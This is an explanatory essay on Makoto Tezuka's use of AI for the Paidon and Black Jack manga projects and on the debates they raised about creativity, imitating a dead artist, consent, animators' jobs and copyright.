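By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4, available through ChatGPT, could write a coherent story and answer questions about it, and Stable Diffusion could make pictures from written descriptions. That June, Tezuka Productions and Keio announced TEZUKA2023, a project to make a new episode of *Black Jack* with both tools for the manga's 50th anniversary.

Accounts differ on who led it. The Asia Business Daily's *Text and Illustration by 'ChatGPT'... Atom Author's New Work Controversy* names Tezuka, while unwire.hk (2023) describes Kurihara as heading the project, with the agreement of the rights holder and the family. Kurihara had applied for support from NEDO, a Japanese state research and development agency, to explore how AI could extend human creativity. Perhaps both accounts are right, and Kurihara ran the research while Tezuka led the creative work, as in 2020.

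The preparation was similar to the work on *Paidon*. Staff at Tezuka Productions were to divide the old stories into scenes and do a first analysis, and Keio would then study the characters, dialogue and structure in more detail. The researchers expected that a language model could easily produce a story with a tidy beginning, middle and end, but that the story would be ordinary, and they wanted stranger connections between events.

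*AI helps create new 'Black Jack' Manga episode* (2023), a *Yomiuri Shimbun* report carried by Asia News Network, says the AI analyzed text from 200 *Black Jack* episodes and 20,000 images of characters' faces. A user could then start a story with a few keywords. In an example from The Asia Business Daily, a remote island and the coronavirus led to a plot about Black Jack working with islanders to save infected children.

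The plot of the published episode came out of a longer exchange with the AI. Liu (2023), in *Mega Man Manga Artist Worked on AI Black Jack Chapter*, names the film director Kaizo Hayashi, the character designer Tsunogai, and Ikehara, the former assistant, among the people involved. They asked the AI what they should do, and Hayashi said it felt like talking to someone. GPT-4 produced the general plot and short character biographies, and the image generator produced faces. Artists from inside and outside Tezuka Productions then drew every page, so the manga contains no AI-generated images.

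The 32-page episode, titled "Heartbeat Mark II" in English (Pineda, 2023), appeared on 22 November 2023 in *Weekly Shonen Champion*, the magazine that had published the original series. In it, Black Jack has to find out why blood tumours are growing on an artificial heart that is supposed to be faultless. Tezuka said he was surprised that the AI had clearly suggested the sanctity of life as a theme, and he called the result "a very 'Black Jack' work". The theme is less surprising given that the AI had material from 200 episodes about a surgeon.

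*Automated Plot Generation Based on Narrative Structure to Inspire Creativity* (Higasa, Kawamura and Kurihara, 2023), a paper from the two universities, describes a plot generator built around the structure of stories. People recruited online rated its plots as more interesting than those from a large language model, with better ups and downs. This may explain why Kurihara's team did not simply ask GPT-4 for a story, but the paper mentions neither manga project, so it is not evidence of what either one used.

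In *Automatic generation for story structures based on characteristics of combination* (2023), Murai, Aoyama, Ohta and colleagues at Future University Hakodate analysed 219 episodes of *Black Jack* using 43 basic plot patterns and five character types. They then wrote software that generates new story structures from the results. Experts judged that these structures captured the characteristics of Osamu Tezuka's stories. The paper's subtitle refers to a future *Black Jack* story, but there is no evidence that the published episode used this software.

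The closest match is a report from Kurihara's group three months after publication. In *Proposal for an Interactive Story Generation System Based on Narrative Structure Analysis*, Kawamura, Watanabe and colleagues (2024) developed a story system with GPT-4 and had professional creators use it. The stories were consistent and followed the users' instructions, but they lacked novelty and did not show enough of the characters' emotions. The abstract does not name TEZUKA2023, but the laboratory, the model and the kind of user are the same, so this is probably the system used for the episode or a closely related one.

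Tezuka's role changed between the two projects. For *Paidon*, a company brought him the idea, and he chose among finished outlines and made sense of the one he liked. In 2023 he again helped lead the project, but other creators did much of the questioning and rewriting. Popverse quotes him as saying beforehand that various creators would "actually collaborate with AI" this time. ABS-CBN's *New 'Black Jack' manga episode to be released using AI* reports that the organisers also hoped generative AI would leave people with less to do than *Paidon* had. GPT-4 may have reduced the work of plotting, since it could respond to questions and the earlier program could not, but people still did the drawing by hand.

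If the Keio report does describe the same system, GPT-4 could write a sensible plot, but its users had to supply more of the surprising ideas themselves than with the first program. Most of the first program's plots in 2020 made no sense, but they contained ideas that Tezuka would not have had.

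## What does he say about AI and creative work, and what do critics answer?

Tezuka gave his fullest account of AI and creative work in an interview that Kioxia published in February 2020, the day before *Paidon* appeared. He said he did not believe that only people could be creative. In his view, all artists work by combining things that already exist, and the new combination is what excites people. He thought computers could help because they are good at gathering material to combine.

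But someone has to choose what to combine, and he thought this took a sense of purpose and "sensitivity". He thought machines had neither, so they could not make anything "perfect" alone. As an example, he told Google Arts & Culture later that year that a computer game can express a character's strength as a number, but in a manga strength is also mental and varies with the situation and with who else is there.

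Although artists clearly combine existing things, combining isn't creative by itself. Shuffling a pack of cards also makes new combinations, and nobody calls it creative. Most of the creativity must then lie in choosing among the combinations, and a critic could reply that the person who chooses is the only creator. Tezuka could accept most of that, since his work on the plots for *Paidon* was largely choosing. He also said that as a creator he didn't want to define what only people can do, and would rather find out where technology is useful.

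Akita Publishing, which published the 2023 *Black Jack* episode, took a similar position. It called AI "a good partner and assistant" but said it "cannot read and enjoy this manga itself" (AFP report in Malay Mail, 2023).

Tezuka was talking about tools that are now out of date. The program he used in 2020 produced lists of keywords, and newer models have long since surpassed the GPT-4 of 2023. In September 2026 the accountant Yuya Matsumoto released the first 178 pages of a manga about an accountant in a fantasy world. According to アニメボックス's *AI活用事例* (2026), a press release from his company, AI drew the pictures and he thought up most of the story. *Paidon* did the reverse, with an AI plot and human artists. Matsumoto also built an AI to check the quality of the pages, but dropped it because a person did this better. This case supports Tezuka's belief that people must finish the work, although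 one failed checker can't show that he will always be right.

### From surprise to imitation

In 2020 Tezuka also seemed to think that AI was most useful when it surprised him. The main source for this is Orihara, the Kioxia engineer, who told Google Arts & Culture that Tezuka had wanted only inspiration from the AI. Orihara said this might have been the most important thing he learned from the project. Kioxia presented the program's eccentric ideas as a strength and called them the "seeds of the plot".

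However, surprise is easy to produce. A page of words picked at random from a dictionary would also contain things Tezuka had never thought of, without any analysis of his father's stories. Using those stories is justified only if the AI's surprises suit Osamu Tezuka, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do. Better models did not solve the problem either. The Keio researchers who gave professional creators a GPT-4 story system found its stories consistent but not very novel.

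When Tezuka announced the *Black Jack* project in June 2023, he called his own proposal "outrageous" and said he was "half doubting that it is going to work", according to Schley's *Tezuka Productions Plans AI-Generated Black Jack Chapter*. He also said that AI would not produce anything better than his father's originals and that a work scoring 50 out of 100 would be considerable, according to *AI manga?*, a Kyodo news agency report in the South China Morning Post. When the episode came out in November, he accepted that not everyone would be happy with it and hoped it would lead to more discussion.

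These claims are modest and easy to defend, but they don't explain why anyone should publish a half-marks story under the name of *Black Jack*. According to The Asia Business Daily, Tezuka said the project was more than a new release, and that he wanted to research how far AI could enter into human creativity and the pursuit of fun. A laboratory could have done some of that research without a national magazine, but it would not have started the public discussion he wanted.

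In March 2025 Tezuka described a different goal at a symposium called "The Future of AI-driven Animation Expression", part of the third Niigata International Animation Film Festival (15–20 March; Screen Daily, 2025). The Japanese outlet Pia reported the event, and *Osamu Tezuka's Son Sparks Outrage for Using AI*, an article on the entertainment site ComicBook.com, gives his remarks in English. Tezuka said that how well an anime reproduces the original author's drawings is a very important measure of its quality. He said that if an AI learned from the manga and the anime used the AI's drawings, the result could be closer to the original and please the audience.

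He said he had been researching this for five years, using his father's manga. He could now say clearly that "animation can be made with the lines drawn by Tezuka Osamu", but "it is not yet possible to add direction to it". "Direction" here probably means staging, like how a character moves and how long a shot lasts. If so, the AI could imitate the drawings, but a person still had to decide what to do with them. That fits what he said in 2020 about machines lacking purpose. The word "yet" suggests he expected this to change, but a single word in a translation is weak evidence.

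At the symposium he wanted AI to reproduce his father's drawing as closely as possible. Five years earlier he was working on *Paidon*, for which he had wanted something he had never seen before. His position on AI is also hard to reconcile with *Pluto*, since he let Urasawa abandon his father's style completely. He might say that *Pluto* was a new work, while an anime of an existing manga has an original to match, though he also spoke of making an anime "in the style of Tezuka Osamu", which could just as well be a new story.

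A manga news account on X shared his remarks, and the post spread quickly. One user called his work disrespectful to his late father. Others said he should have spent the five years learning to draw or animate, which is unfair because he had directed a long-running anime series twenty years earlier. One of them also complained that he was recreating his father's work without making it original. That criticism is better, because *Pluto* succeeded through its originality.

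Other directors at the festival defended handmade work. Kiyotaka Oshiyama, who won the top prize for *Look Back*, said that making anime by hand would become harder but more valuable. Adam Elliot, the Australian director of *Memoir of a Snail*, said he thought human beings would always create the best art.

### "If my father were alive"

Tezuka's best-known argument is that his father would have used AI. He told Google Arts & Culture in 2020 that Osamu Tezuka was very curious, would have been amused by *Paidon* and would have wanted to go ahead with it. He added that people had criticized almost every new work his father made, and his father had ignored the criticism. At the 2023 press conference he said his father would "definitely" have used AI.

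In *Japan's Manga Artists Can't Ignore AI Anymore* (*Straits Times*, 28 July 2025), Sim repeats the claim and includes Makoto Tezuka's reason, that Osamu Tezuka had "mass-produced manga with very high quality without enough people" and could have made even more with AI. Makoto Tezuka said this in 2023, so the article is not evidence that he made a new statement in 2025.

His father's life offers a fair amount of support for this. Osamu Tezuka produced around 700 titles, far more than he could have finished alone, and he hired assistants for the routine parts. His studio put *Astro Boy* on television every week by accepting cheaper, jerkier animation. He liked trying new techniques. Someone with those habits would probably have let a computer fill in black areas, and his son, who was 27 when Osamu died, is well placed to guess at his temperament.

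The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Osamu Tezuka's work. In *Paradox of Tezuka's AI and "Tezuka AI"*, a seminar talk at Waseda University, Nishimura (2025) says that Osamu made his robots likeable and human but portrayed AI negatively, emphasizing its power to destroy. In *Phoenix*, for example, computers that govern the last human cities start a nuclear war. In *Legend of the Forest*, one of his last films, Osamu drew the humans who attack the forest in the cheap style of television animation, so he clearly had mixed feelings about his own use of that style.

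None of this settles the matter, because a person can fear a computer that rules a city and still welcome one that draws panel borders. Osamu also never saw anything like the tools his son used, and Nishimura points out that technology developed since Osamu's death has moved today's idea of AI far from Osamu's.

Even if Tezuka is right about his father, the argument doesn't justify much. An artist who uses AI on his own manga can redraw or discard whatever he dislikes, but he can't do that when other people train a program on his work and publish the results after his death. Osamu Tezuka hired assistants, but that doesn't show he wanted them to keep producing new Osamu Tezuka manga without him. He cared a good deal about how his work reached readers, and for years he refused to let a publisher shrink his pages to fit a paperback. His indifference to critics doesn't support the argument either,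 because the complaints he ignored were about manga he had chosen to make.

### Imitating a dead artist

After news of the *Black Jack* project broke in 2023, devoted fans said that it disrespected a dead man's work and that his son was exploiting the legacy for money, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The charge about money is the weaker one. Makoto Tezuka does own part of the company, and new publicity helps to sell old manga, but two short works in four years are unlikely to make him rich. The charge of disrespect is more serious because Osamu Tezuka can't refuse, correct the result or tell readers that he dislikes it, and whatever appears in his style may affect how people remember him.

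Kurihara tried to answer this in a Keio University magazine (2020), where he distinguished TEZUKA2020 from projects that use technology to revive the dead. He said the aim was for living people to use AI to create the manga that Osamu Tezuka might draw if he were still alive. But the project's first slogan had promised to bring him back to life, and not everyone saw the difference. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held an event on AI as a technology to "revive" people, and paired the project with one that recreated the singer Misora Hibari, who also died in 1989. Kurihara's distinction helps against a charge of deception, since nobody pretended that Osamu Tezuka had made *Paidon*, but it doesn't address the objection that he never gave his permission.

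Other artists have been able to consent to AI being trained on their work. The Asia Business Daily mentions Lee Hyun-se, a South Korean comics artist, then 67, who had begun training an AI on all his works so that comics in his style could keep appearing after his death. Anime Corner describes a more cautious arrangement at the Japanese company Salamander Pictures, which trained a model on drawings by the concept artist Kenichiro Tomiyasu. He gives it a rough sketch, it produces about 100 versions, and he picks the one closest to his style. The company plans to destroy the model when the work is finished to prevent misuse.

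Makoto Tezuka had something closer to his father's consent when he made his part of *Legend of the Forest*. He based it on his father's notes, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Legend of the Forest Part 2*. Osamu Tezuka had at least wanted that film to exist, but he left no notes for *Paidon*.

Lack of consent can't be the whole objection, though, because Osamu Tezuka never agreed to *Pluto* either. If every new work needed the dead author's permission, most adaptations of old books would be wrong. The difference is imitation. Urasawa signed his own name to *Pluto*, drew it in his own style and took the blame for any failure, while the AI projects attracted attention because their results might look and read like Osamu Tezuka's own work. That is a good reason to be warier of the AI projects, but it would apply equally to a human artist hired to copy his style.

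In the Kioxia interview, the AI consultant Tomoe Ishizumi offered a more favourable comparison, a new painting in the style of Rembrandt that a team made with AI in 2016. She had heard no criticism of it. But Rembrandt died in 1669, while many people who worked with Osamu Tezuka or grew up reading his manga are still alive and have more reason to feel that someone is taking liberties with his work.

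A Google Arts & Culture article claims that *Paidon* was well received partly because the team admitted its difficulties and partly because fans trusted Makoto Tezuka. Members of the project contributed to the article, so it is not neutral, but the response in 2020 does seem to have been calmer than in 2023.

### Jobs and copyright

By 2023 the argument about AI had widened beyond Osamu Tezuka's work. That March, a writer using the name Rootport published *Cyberpunk: Peach John*, a manga of more than 100 pages with AI pictures. He said it took him six weeks and that he had "absolutely zero" talent for drawing, which alarmed professional artists.

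Tezuka replied that his own project used AI as a tool to support people, not to replace them. His record so far backs this up, since both projects needed many people and human artists drew every page.

In late 2024, Tezuka gave a less reassuring interview to KaKa Creation, one of two companies behind the anime *Twins Hinahima*, though there is no sign that he worked on it. Hodgkins (2024), in *Frontier Works, KaKa Creation Reveal Twins Hinahima AI Anime*, reports that more than 95% of its shots would use AI, with people making the final edits by hand. The companies called this "supportive AI" and presented it as a remedy for labour shortages and long hours. *Anime made with 95% AI sparks mixed reactions* (2024) recounts that Tezuka, in the interview, compared AI tools to the people his father had hired to draw borders and fill in solid colours. He joked that his father probably wouldn't have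 needed assistants any more.

Many artists fear this. Some of them learned the trade by doing this kind of dull work. Shigeto Ikehara, the former assistant who helped with both of Tezuka's AI projects, later drew his own manga. Tezuka does not seem to have said where future artists would get that training.

The anime industry does have a shortage of workers. DW reports that Japan produced as many as 300 television anime in 2023, while a 2024 survey found that the people making them were overworked and badly paid. One critic of *Twins Hinahima* replied that companies should pay animators properly before turning to AI. AI might relieve an exhausted workforce, but it might also let studios avoid offering the wages that would attract more people.

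Tezuka is in a stronger position on copyright than most users of AI, because Tezuka Productions controls the manga his teams used. But the company could give permission only for his father's work, not for the enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures already used to train GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion. Kyodo's report lists this kind of training among Japanese artists' main worries, and Tezuka doesn't address it in his published replies.

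Neither Makoto Tezuka nor Tezuka Productions appears to have commented publicly in 2025 or 2026 on AI companies training on Osamu Tezuka's manga, on licensing it to them or on video generators. The company has said little even about a fairly harmless use of AI. In March 2025 the public broadcaster NHK showed a full-colour version of the 1964 film *Astro Boy: Hero of Space*, which had been partly black and white. Cayanan notes in *1964 Astro Boy* that NHK said the restorers had used AI, while Tezuka Productions mentioned only the latest technology. Neither said whether the AI was generative.
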